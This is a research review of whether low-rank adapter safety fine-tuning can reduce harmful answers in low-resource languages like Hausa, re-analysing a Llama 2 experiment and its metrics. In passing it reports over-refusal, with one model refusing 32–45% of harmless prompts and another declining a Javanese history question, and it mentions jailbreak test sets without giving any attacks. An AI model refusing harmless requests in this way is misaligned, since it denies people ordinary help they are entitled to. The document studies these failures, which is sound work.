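# Parameter-efficient safety fine-tuning for low-resource languages, and whether it works when pre-training coverage is poor

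## Safety alignment, low-resource languages and low-rank adapters

Parameter-efficient safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests by training a small set of weights and leaving the rest unchanged. It takes little compute, which makes it attractive for languages that the large AI companies serve badly. For example, a team might have one or two graphics processors (GPUs) and an openly available model that is very weak in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria and Niger. The team wants the model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa as reliably as it does in English. Can it achieve this by training an adapter, a small add-on to the model?

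Language models need better safety alignment in low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a case in which the open model GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people. The review also calls the gains from low-rank adapters "rather marginal" as long as the underlying model lacks the language. An adapter could fall short because it is too small to hold what it has to learn, or because the base model has learned so little Hausa that no amount of safety training would work. Telling these causes apart requires some understanding of what each stage of training does.

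### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns nearly all its Hausa vocabulary and grammar at this stage, if the text included any Hausa. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety alignment is the part of post-training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output while still answering harmless requests.

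The simplest tool for it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers collect pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, and adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives that answer a higher probability, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token $y_t$, given the prompt and the answer so far. In safety training, $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ is a refusal. A model that already knows the language may not need many such pairs. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained safety adapters for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and kept whichever adapter gave the least harmful model. If each refusal is fifty words long, 2,500 of them contain 125,000 words, about the length of one long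 novel, and most of that text repeats the same apology. Such a set can show a model when to refuse, but it seems unlikely to teach the model a language such as Hausa.

A team that plans to teach the model some Hausa first and address safety afterwards risks weakening the refusals the model already has, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens them even when the data is harmless. When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school mathematics, the share of unsafe answers on one English test of harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 27.8%.

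SFT only shows the model what to do. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also shows it what not to do. The older way of learning from preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model on people's choices between answers and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (for safety, usually the refusal) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the harmful one). For any answer $y$, write $s(y)$ for the distance that training has moved its log-probability from where a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ puts it:

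$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss, averaged over all the pairs, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, normally the result of SFT. So $s(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

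At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss for each pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training then raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 5, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The gradient from this pair also shrinks, because it carries a factor that drops from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have relatively more influence on the weights.

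In the standard recipe, the reference model generates candidate answers, and people or another model then chooses between them. This works well in English. But if the model writes broken Hausa, a preference between two of its Hausa answers carries little information about safety. Developers could write or translate the pairs instead, but translation quality then becomes a concern.

### Low-rank adapters

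Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Adam, the usual optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight, in addition to the weight and its gradient. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods freeze the model and train a small number of parameters instead. Some insert extra layers, which slow the model down a little. Others learn a few vectors that go in front of the prompt, which leaves less room for the prompt itself.

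Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids both drawbacks. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, the weight matrices, which multiply the vectors that pass through it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each chosen matrix $W_0$ as it is and learning a correction to it, so that $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$. With a scaling constant $\alpha$, the calculation for an incoming vector $x$ is

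$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $A$ is $r \times k$ and $B$ is $d \times r$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ maps the input vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those to a vector of length $d$. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, one can add the correction to $W_0$ permanently, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

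For a $d \times k$ weight matrix, LoRA at rank $r$ trains $r(d+k)$ weights instead of $dk$ (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires 131,072 trained weights, or 0.78% of the full 16,777,216.

For any input vector, the adapter can correct the output only by a mixture of the same 16 directions, out of 4,096. Whether 16 is enough depends on what the adapter has to learn. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the change a model needs to adapt to a new task has a low rank. That sounds plausible for a habit such as refusing, but much less obvious for a whole language. Raising $r$ to the full rank of each matrix and adapting all of them makes LoRA roughly equivalent to full fine-tuning.

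Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) cut memory use further in *QLoRA* by storing the frozen model at 4 bits per weight. The adapter stays at 16 bits and is trained with gradients that pass back through the compressed weights. This let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU, whereas ordinary 16-bit full fine-tuning needs more than 780 GB.

Hardware is therefore not the obstacle for the Hausa team. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of financial language models, lists the memory needed to fine-tune Llama 3 8B with rank-8 adapters and batches of four examples as about 31 GB with the base model at 16 bits and a little over 8 GB at 4 bits. The method has since become routine. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to biology for the same reason, that one commodity GPU is enough for a model with several billion parameters.

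The same table in *FinLoRA* shows that halving the rank from 8 to 4 halves the number of trained weights, from 4.72 million to 2.36 million, but saves only about 0.01 GB, because nearly all of the memory is used for other things. If an adapter performs poorly because it is too small, the team can therefore raise the rank severalfold with little extra memory. If the base model does not know Hausa, the fix is much harder, because the team needs a large amount of Hausa text and the computing time to train on it, and one or two GPUs may not be enough. The two failures can look the same, since in both cases the model goes on answering harmful requests in Hausa.

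### Low-resource languages and pre-training coverage

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few datasets, regardless of how many people speak it. Javanese and Urdu each have tens of millions of speakers and are regularly classed as low-resource. Researchers disagree on which languages qualify. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses the grouping from NLLB, a large machine-translation project, in which Hausa, Igbo, Javanese, Armenian and Urdu count as low-resource and Turkish counts as high-resource. The studies reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues treat Hindi, Kazakh, Singlish and Hausa all as low-resource. Singlish is the colloquial English of Singapore, so a model that handles English well starts with a large advantage on it. An encouraging result "for low-resource languages" may therefore come from a language that the base model already handled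 fairly well.

The narrower property that matters for an adapter is a language's pre-training coverage in the particular base model, meaning how much text in the language that model saw and how well it represents the language as a result. There are three common ways to estimate this coverage.

The obvious measure of pre-training coverage is the language's share of the pre-training tokens, but hardly anyone can look it up. Many developers publish a model's weights but not the text they trained it on, and Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, point out that the mix of languages is transparent only where the pre-training data is available. Safety data can be just as opaque. Shen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 did not reveal which languages their safety training covered. Researchers therefore use substitutes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages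 in Activation Space* (2026), for example, uses each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That share is a guess at what any given developer used after filtering the web and adding other sources. Even the true share would not show how much text the model saw in the language, since 0.01% of a trillion tokens is 100 million tokens and 0.01% of 15 trillion is 1.5 billion.

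Fertility, the number of tokens per word, can be measured without undisclosed information about a model. A tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, takes its vocabulary from a training corpus. Strings that were frequent in the corpus become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces, so text in a language that was scarce there is split into many short fragments. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens for the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. With the GPT-5 tokenizer, English takes 1.22 tokens per word, Hausa 1.64, Yoruba 2.26 and Amharic, which has its own script, 8.97. The count depends on the tokenizer as well as the language, since Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer but only 2.5 times as many with that of Google's Gemma 4.

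A high number of tokens per word suggests that pre-training covered a language poorly, but a low number is only weak evidence of good coverage. Hausa has 1.64 tokens per word and Swahili has 1.87, yet few would conclude that GPT-5 knows Hausa better. Hausa is written in the Latin alphabet, whose common letter sequences are already in the vocabulary, while Swahili combines subject, tense and object in a single long verb, which raises its count for grammatical reasons. The measure also doesn't work for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words, so researchers count tokens per character instead. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* provides further evidence that token counts are an incomplete measure. It compares, across languages, a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with its assistant persona. The more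 tokens a language needed, the less its direction resembled the English one, but Common Crawl share still predicted this resemblance after controlling for token counts.

The remaining measure looks inside the model. Kargaran and colleagues take 100 English sentences and their translations, run all of them through the model, and turn each sentence into one vector at every layer by averaging its token vectors, with more weight on the later tokens. Then they check, for each sentence, whether its vector lies closer to that of its own translation than to any other, in both directions. With $c_{ij}$ as the similarity (the cosine) between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, the score at a given layer is

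$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

which is simply the share of sentences that find their partner. An average over the layers gives one number for the language. The comparison with wrong partners is there for a reason: in some languages even unrelated sentences get similar vectors, so a high similarity proves nothing by itself. Chance plays almost no part, since a random match succeeds about once in 200 tries.

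Across nine models, these scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with results on reading and knowledge tests, which is impressive for a method that needs only 100 translated sentences. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed commercial models. The tests were also multiple-choice, so they measure whether a model can understand a passage in Hausa, and much less whether it can write a decent sentence in Hausa. Comprehension may matter more for refusals, because if the model's internal representation of a harmful request in Hausa is close to that of the same request in English, the model may apply the refusal it learned in English.

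### Four ways to score safety

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. An "attack" here can be simply a harmful request written in Hausa. ASR is adequate for well-covered languages, but it can mislead badly when the model has little ability in the language. A model can comply with a harmful prompt, refuse it, or produce something irrelevant, such as a repetition of the question or nonsense, and ASR does not distinguish the last two.

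Shen and colleagues therefore sort answers into harmful, harmless (the model saw the intent and refused) and irrelevant, and work out two figures. The harmful rate is the number of harmful answers divided by harmful plus harmless ones, with the irrelevant answers left out. The following rate is the share of all answers that are not irrelevant, whether they comply or refuse. If one judge sorts the answers for all three figures, ASR is the product of the other two:

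$$\text{ASR} = \text{harmful rate} \times \text{following rate}$$

None of these figures measures how the model responds to harmless requests. That requires measuring over-refusal, the share of such requests that the model refuses.

A hypothetical example shows why a team should want all four. Three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in Hausa. Model A understands Hausa and usually refuses the harmful prompts. Model B mostly produces incoherent text. Model C responds to every prompt with the same one-sentence apology in Hausa.

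| | Harmful answers | Refusals | Irrelevant answers | ASR | Harmful rate | Following rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 88 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 98% | 6% |
| Model B | 8 | 12 | 80 | 8% | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Model C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the three, but it is the only usable one. B's ASR is slightly lower because B rarely answers at all, and it still complies with four in ten of the harmful requests it understands. C complies with none of the harmful prompts, but it is useless.

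The same arithmetic can make a language improvement look like a safety failure. If the team improves B's Hausa so that its following rate rises from 20% to 80% while the harmful rate stays at 40%, ASR rises from 8% to 32%. The added danger is real because the model produces more harmful text, but it refuses just as often as before when it understands the request. Anyone who compares an adapter before and after extra language training needs to know which of the two rates changed.

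When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4, now a very old model, its harmful rate in Hausa was 32% and its following rate (the share of answers relevant to the prompt) was 76%, so about 24% of all its answers were both relevant and harmful. In Turkish, the two rates were 1% and 98%. Translation errors may account for some of the irrelevant Hausa answers. A translation program turned the English prompts into Hausa and the answers back into English before GPT-4, which also served as the judge, classified them. A bad translation in either direction can make a relevant answer look irrelevant.

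In current open models, the gap in harmful-answer rates between English and other languages ranges from almost nothing to more than ten percentage points. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave a harmful answer to none of 200 English prompts but to 13.7% of their translations, averaged over dozens of large and small languages. Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% in both English and translation. GPT-OSS-20B also stayed below 1%, but it refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless prompts.

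## The claim that gains are marginal without pre-training coverage

Lemofouet and colleagues make the claim about marginal gains in the discussion section of their review. They apply it to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, synthetic data and cross-lingual transfer, in which a behaviour trained in one language appears in another. They think these techniques might help, but call them "poorly validated" for African languages and their gains "rather marginal" as long as the pre-trained model lacks coverage. In their view, the model represents these languages too weakly from the start, "which makes recovery of any kind of multilingual representation impossible".

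These claims are hard to reconcile. If a technique is poorly validated for African languages, hardly anyone has tested it there, so nobody can know that its gains are marginal. The claim that adding a language to a trained model is "impossible" is stronger still, and would need evidence that researchers tried and failed.

The review does not calculate how large the gains are. Its authors started from about 1,500 records in three databases, cut them to 242 with a keyword filter, had the language model Claude Sonnet screen those down to 70, and kept 50 after checking by hand. They describe the 50 studies in prose, method by method, without computing a pooled estimate (an average effect across studies). Pooling would be difficult because the studies use different models, tests and definitions of a low-resource language. The sentence about marginal gains also has no citation, so it is best read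 as the overall impression of people who know the literature.

The impression appears to come from three studies that Lemofouet and colleagues cite earlier in the review for the view that pre-training coverage is the main bottleneck. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) examined where safety-related features lie inside a model, and Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) examined how teaching a model a new language disturbs its refusals. Of the three, only Shen and colleagues gave a model the same safety training in high- and low-resource languages and compared the gains. The claim therefore rests largely on one experiment, published in 2024, with a model that is now very old.

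### The experiment with Llama 2

Shen and colleagues began with GPT-4, whose harmful rate was 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones. They could not retrain GPT-4 to find out why, so they took the base version of the open model Llama-2-7B, which had only been pre-trained, and aligned it themselves.

Their safety data came from HH-RLHF, a set of English conversations from Anthropic in which people marked the better of two answers. A translation model, NLLB-1.3B, translated the examples into nine other languages. The high-resource languages were English, Simplified Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh (the main variety of Mongolian) and Kamba (a Bantu language of Kenya). The training data was balanced across languages, so neither group had more safety data.

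For SFT, they trained a LoRA adapter on all ten languages together. For RLHF, they trained a reward model on the translated pairs, then trained the SFT model further with 1,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which pushed the model towards answers with a high reward and penalised it for moving far from the SFT model. They tested these models and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had aligned itself, in the same way as GPT-4, with NLLB translating the harmful requests and GPT-4 judging the answers.

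The table gives the averages for each group. The last two columns show how many of 100 harmful prompts got a harmful answer. They come from multiplying each language's harmful rate by its following rate and then averaging.

| | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource | Harmful answers per 100, high-resource | Harmful answers per 100, low-resource |
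|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 25.3 | 19.9 |
| SFT with LoRA | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% | 21.8 | 19.9 |
| RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% | 32.4 | 20.9 |

SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and by 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. RLHF lowered it by 11.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. Meta's alignment lowered it far more, by 41.8 and 23.4 points, but its effect was also much larger in the high-resource languages.

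These differences follow from the rates in the table, but the preprint also gives other figures for the same gains. Its table of improvements lists a 23.0-point gain from SFT in high-resource languages, although the fall from 77.4 to 57.4 is 20.0 points. In the text, Shen and colleagues put the low-resource gain from SFT at "less than 7%" and the gain from RLHF at zero. Some of the subtractions seem to swap the two base rates, since 80.4 minus 57.4 is 23.0 and 77.4 minus 70.6 is 6.8.

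The results for individual languages show which base rate belongs to which group. The five high-resource languages average 77.4% before training and the five low-resource ones 80.4%, so the correct gains for SFT are 20.0 and 9.8 points respectively. With these figures, the low-resource languages got about half the benefit of the others, whereas 23.0 and 6.8 would mean less than a third. The abstract Shen and colleagues published in the ACL 2024 proceedings describes the effect of training in lower-resource languages as "minimal improvement", which fits RLHF well but understates the gain from SFT.

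### Hausa improved more than French

The effect of SFT on individual languages varies a great deal around the group averages. The next table shows the effect on each language, ordered by how much the harmful rate fell.

| Language | Group | Harmful rate before | Harmful rate after | Fall in points | Harmful answers per 100, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 86% | 52% | 34 | 22.4 → 17.2 |
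| Spanish | High | 79% | 54% | 25 | 22.9 → 18.9 |
| Hausa | Low | 89% | 69% | 20 | 25.8 → 22.1 |
| Chinese | High | 76% | 59% | 17 | 28.9 → 24.8 |
| Portuguese | High | 76% | 60% | 16 | 25.1 → 22.8 |
| Igbo | Low | 82% | 70% | 12 | 14.8 → 16.1 |
| Halh | Low | 83% | 73% | 10 | 19.9 → 19.0 |
| French | High | 70% | 62% | 8 | 27.3 → 25.4 |
| Urdu | Low | 74% | 68% | 6 | 17.8 → 19.0 |
| Kamba | Low | 74% | 73% | 1 | 21.5 → 23.4 |

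Hausa improved as much as the average high-resource language, and Igbo and Halh both improved more than French. English accounts for a good part of the gap between the groups. Without it, the average fall in harmful rate in the high-resource group is 16.5 points instead of 20.0. Hausa started with the highest harmful rate of all ten languages, so it had the most room to improve. It still ended with a higher rate than any high-resource language.

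This weakens the link to pre-training coverage, which Shen and colleagues did not measure. They sorted languages by how much data is generally available in each, following NLLB's categories, and reasonably assumed that Llama 2 had seen little text in the low-resource ones. But if coverage determines how much a model gains from safety training, the gains should also track coverage within each group, which two labels can't show. A score such as MEXA's, which measures how closely a model's representation of a sentence matches that of its translation, would have allowed a much better test.

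The training was also weak in every language. After SFT, the model gave irrelevant answers to about two thirds of the English prompts, and when its answer was relevant, it still complied 52% of the time. Most of this is unrelated to language. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, and Shen and colleagues point out that their data, which was all about safety and ethics, could not teach it to follow instructions. The preferred answer in an HH-RLHF pair is also just the better of two answers and need not be a refusal. A team that wants to improve refusals in Hausa today would start from a quite different model, one that already works as an assistant and refuses in English.

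Llama-2-7B-Chat is closer to that situation, and its results are more encouraging than the phrase "rather marginal" suggests. It comes from the same pre-trained model, so it had the same coverage of Hausa and Urdu at the end of pre-training. Yet its harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 23.4 points below the base model's, more than twice the gain from SFT. Poor coverage may limit what alignment can achieve, but evidently it still allows a reduction of more than ten points.

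The absolute rates should be read with some caution. Llama-2-7B-Chat has an English harmful rate of 30% here, while *SafeMERGE* reports 5.0% unsafe answers from the same model on a different English test. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues told GPT-4, the judge, to label an answer harmful if the model "engages with the request on-topic", so a relevant but cautious answer could count as harmful. This would inflate the rates in all languages but matter less for the comparison between them.

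### Twenty harmful answers before, twenty after

The harmful rate can fall without reducing the number of harmful answers, because it is calculated only over relevant answers. Before SFT, the model gave a relevant answer to 24.8% of prompts in the low-resource languages, and about 80% of those answers were harmful. Multiplying the two averages gives 19.9 harmful answers per 100 prompts. After SFT, the model gave a relevant answer to 28.2% of prompts, and 70.6% of those answers were harmful, which again gives 19.9.

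In the high-resource languages, the same calculation gives a fall from 25.5 to 21.7. Multiplying averages is only approximate, since a language with a high harmful rate may have a low following rate. Multiplying the two rates for each language and then averaging, as in the tables above, gives 25.3 and 21.8, and leaves both low-resource figures at 19.9.

On average, SFT did not reduce harmful answers in the low-resource languages. Refusals rose from 4.9 to 8.3 per 100 prompts, but irrelevant answers fell by the same amount, from 75.2 to 71.8, so in the totals the added refusals replaced irrelevant answers. In the high-resource languages, refusals rose from 7.7 to 16.0, and some of the added refusals replaced harmful answers.

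The attack success rate is misleading on its own because it also depends on how often the model follows the prompt. By that measure, SFT achieved nothing in the low-resource languages, and Meta's alignment made things worse in the high-resource ones, where Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 32.4 harmful answers per 100 prompts, against 25.3 for the base model. The chat model answers nearly everything, so it produces more harmful text even though a much smaller share of its answers is harmful. The most misleading figure is for RLHF in Hausa, where harmful answers fell from 25.8 to 7.8 per 100, largely because the following rate fell from 29% to 10%.

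In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this objection. They argue that a single jailbreak success rate mixes several causes of failure and so cannot show which one is responsible in a given language. They propose a statistical model with hidden variables to separate these causes.

Shen and colleagues also used only harmful prompts, so their results don't measure over-refusal. If SFT had made Llama 2 more likely to refuse any prompt in Igbo, harmful or not, the results would look like progress. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues illustrate over-refusal with a model that answers a history-class question about the events of 1965 in Indonesia when it is asked in English but refuses when it is asked in Javanese.

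### Full fine-tuning did no better than LoRA

The experiment includes a direct test of whether the adapter was too small. Shen and colleagues repeated the SFT without LoRA, updating all the weights, and compared the two versions:

| | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
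| SFT without LoRA | 56.6% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 29.0% |

Full fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 0.6 points more than LoRA in the low-resource languages and by 0.8 points more in the high-resource ones. If the LoRA adapter had been too small to hold what it had to learn, full fine-tuning should have brought a clear improvement, especially in the low-resource languages. Full fine-tuning also reduced the model's general chat ability in English, as measured by MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10. On single-turn questions, the base model scored 4.78, the LoRA version 5.00 and the fully fine-tuned version 4.34.

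Shen and colleagues print no error bars, but the sampling error can be roughly estimated. If they used 500 prompts per language, a following rate of 28% would yield about 700 relevant answers across the five low-resource languages. A harmful rate of 70% would then have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The ablation could therefore miss a true advantage of a few points for full fine-tuning, but hardly one large enough to close the 13-point gap between the two groups of languages.

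This is the paper's best evidence on the Hausa team's question, and it counts against the explanation that the adapter is too small. But neither version received enough text to learn a language, so the result does not show whether an adapter could learn Hausa from a large corpus. Comparisons on larger training sets are less favourable to LoRA. Shen and colleagues also don't report their adapter's rank.

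### A reward model at chance level

RLHF did worse than SFT in both groups, and Shen and colleagues traced this to the reward model. They trained it on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $R$ is the score that the reward model gives an answer and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in DPO. The loss is small when the preferred answer gets the higher score. The accuracy of the reward model is simply the share of pairs for which that happens, and guessing would achieve 50%.

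The reward model's accuracy was a modest 63.3% in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. It could not distinguish good answers from bad ones in the low-resource group, so for half of the languages, PPO's 1,000 steps optimized a reward that was noise. Shen and colleagues then tried Contrast Instruction, a technique for making reward models more consistent, and accuracy rose to 65.9% in the high-resource group and 49.9% in the low-resource group.

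They blame the base model, which had seen too little text in these languages to judge an answer. That is plausible, and it would be a problem for DPO too, which relies on the same language model to distinguish the two answers. But the translation could have caused the same result. The two answers in an HH-RLHF pair can be quite similar, and if NLLB turns both into poor Kamba, the difference that made people prefer one of them may be gone. Translating the pairs back into English and scoring them with an English reward model would help separate the two explanations. If that model still scored the preferred answers higher, the information must have survived the translation.

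Training on a single language raises the same difficulty. When Shen and colleagues used only the English data, the English harmful rate fell from 86% to 43%. When they used only the Kamba data, the Kamba rate went from 74% to 75%. (English-only training did little for the low-resource languages either. Their average harmful rate was 80.4% before training and 81.6% after, according to the preprint, although the five individual rates after training average 79.6%.) This is the sharpest contrast in the paper, and it shows that this model learned nothing about refusing in Kamba from the Kamba safety examples. But the English examples were original text, while the Kamba examples came from a small translation model, and translation models have little Kamba data themselves.

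### The step from small gains to pre-training coverage

Shen and colleagues argue by elimination that the gap in harmful rates between the two groups of languages "possibly originates" in the shortage of low-resource text in pre-training. The base model complied with harmful requests about equally often in both groups, so the gap did not exist before alignment. The alignment data was balanced, so a shortage of safety examples could not have caused the gap. Summarising the work two years later, Lemofouet and colleagues drop the "possibly" and say that the study identifies coverage as the primary bottleneck.

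The training data was balanced across languages in quantity but not in quality, because NLLB produced all the non-English data and is presumably worse at Kamba than at Spanish. NLLB also translated the test prompts and the answers, which adds errors to the low-resource results even if the model's original answers were fine. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this noise in the evaluation, but do not discuss whether poor translations in the training data held back the gains.

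A direct test would change the pre-training and keep everything else the same, and Shen and colleagues do report such a comparison. They gave the same SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama-2-7B with further training for translation. The harmful rate after SFT was lower with ALMA, and they conclude that adding low-resource text to pre-training helps:

| | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
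|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B after SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| ALMA after SFT | 55.0% | 68.2% | 40.0% | 29.8% |

The conclusion holds only if ALMA was trained on more text in the low-resource languages, and it almost certainly was not. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) built ALMA in two stages, described in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*. They first trained Llama 2 on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, of which 22% was Russian, 20% German, 19% Chinese, 17% English, 14% Czech and 8% Icelandic. They then trained it on 58,000 examples of human translation, some of them from the Flores-200 collection.

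Shen and colleagues cite Flores-200, which covers many low-resource languages, as the source of ALMA's low-resource text. But the checkpoint they link to in a footnote is ALMA-7B-Pretrain, which had been through only the first stage of training and had never been trained on Flores-200, according to the model card reproduced on Replicate's *alma-7b* page. Haoran Xu co-wrote both papers, so the mismatch is odd, and the experiment may have used a different checkpoint. Even then, the model had probably not been trained on most of the low-resource languages in Flores-200. Xu and colleagues wanted to translate between English and the other five languages of the first stage, and their 58,000 examples are far too few to suggest that they used Flores-200 in all its languages.

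The results fit this reading. With ALMA, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages. If extra text in Hausa or Urdu had been responsible, the low-resource group should have gained more. There may also have been no real gain, since 2.4 points would be about one standard error with 500 prompts per language. The number of harmful answers per 100 prompts stayed at about 20 in the low-resource languages and about 22 in the high-resource ones.

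ALMA thus serves more as a control than as a treatment. It shows that giving a model 20 billion more tokens in the wrong languages before safety training changes roughly very little. The missing treatment is to continue pre-training the same model on Hausa text, apply the same SFT, and compare the harmful rate and following rate with ALMA's. A large gain in Hausa but none in Igbo or Kamba would be strong evidence for the coverage explanation.

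Shen and colleagues seem to regard the remedy as untested. In a news article on the Association of American Universities' website, Shen says only that "we hope" more diverse pre-training data could reduce the problem.

The ALMA paper bears on the review's strongest statement, that a model can't recover a multilingual representation it didn't get from pre-training. Llama 2 was a mediocre translator in all five foreign languages that Xu and colleagues chose. The two training stages together raised its average score by more than 12 points on each of two standard measures of translation quality. One billion tokens of ordinary text in the first stage, which took about 18 hours on 16 GPUs, was enough to bring it level with a translation model of 54 billion parameters. These results don't concern safety, and all five languages have far more digital text than Kamba. Xu and colleagues also updated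 all the weights in the first stage and used LoRA only as an option in the second. Still, "impossible" is clearly too strong as a general statement about what later training can add.

The correlation described above between web text and the assistant persona also fits the coverage explanation. It cannot show that coverage is the cause, however, because languages with little web text differ from English in many other ways.

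Lemofouet and colleagues do not cite any repetition of the Llama 2 experiment on a newer model, where the result could well be different. They do list newer training runs whose gains in low-resource languages look more than marginal. Qwen3.5-27B performs almost equally well in English and in translation, which shows that a wide gap is no longer inevitable. We cannot tell from the finished model whether Qwen's developers closed the gap with more pre-training text in these languages or with better safety training.

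## What a low-rank update can teach a model

The Llama 2 experiment is only weak evidence that the adapter's size isn't the obstacle, because the model learned little from the safety data with or without LoRA. English is a cleaner test because modern chat models know it well. If an adapter falls short in English, poor pre-training coverage can't be the reason.

### Refusal training in English

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, fine-tuned four chat models on about 4,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Each prompt came with a safe answer for SFT, and with both a safe and an unsafe answer for DPO. They trained every model both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak, a different set of jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2, a guard model (a separate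 classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe), judged the answers. They checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. All figures in the table are percentages from training on safety data alone.

| Model | Measure | Original | SFT, all weights | SFT, LoRA | DPO, all weights | DPO, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASR | 40.05 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 15.95 | 29.40 |
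| | MMLU | 70.43 | 67.22 | 69.47 | 69.98 | 70.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR | 18.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 6.45 | 11.15 |
| | MMLU | 54.48 | 9.34 | 53.49 | 11.83 | 54.40 |
| Mistral-7B | ASR | 56.70 | 0.00 | 7.15 | 0.05 | 40.00 |
| | MMLU | 56.81 | 6.25 | 53.36 | 0.16 | 55.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASR | 29.55 | 0.10 | 6.10 | 12.05 | 17.40 |
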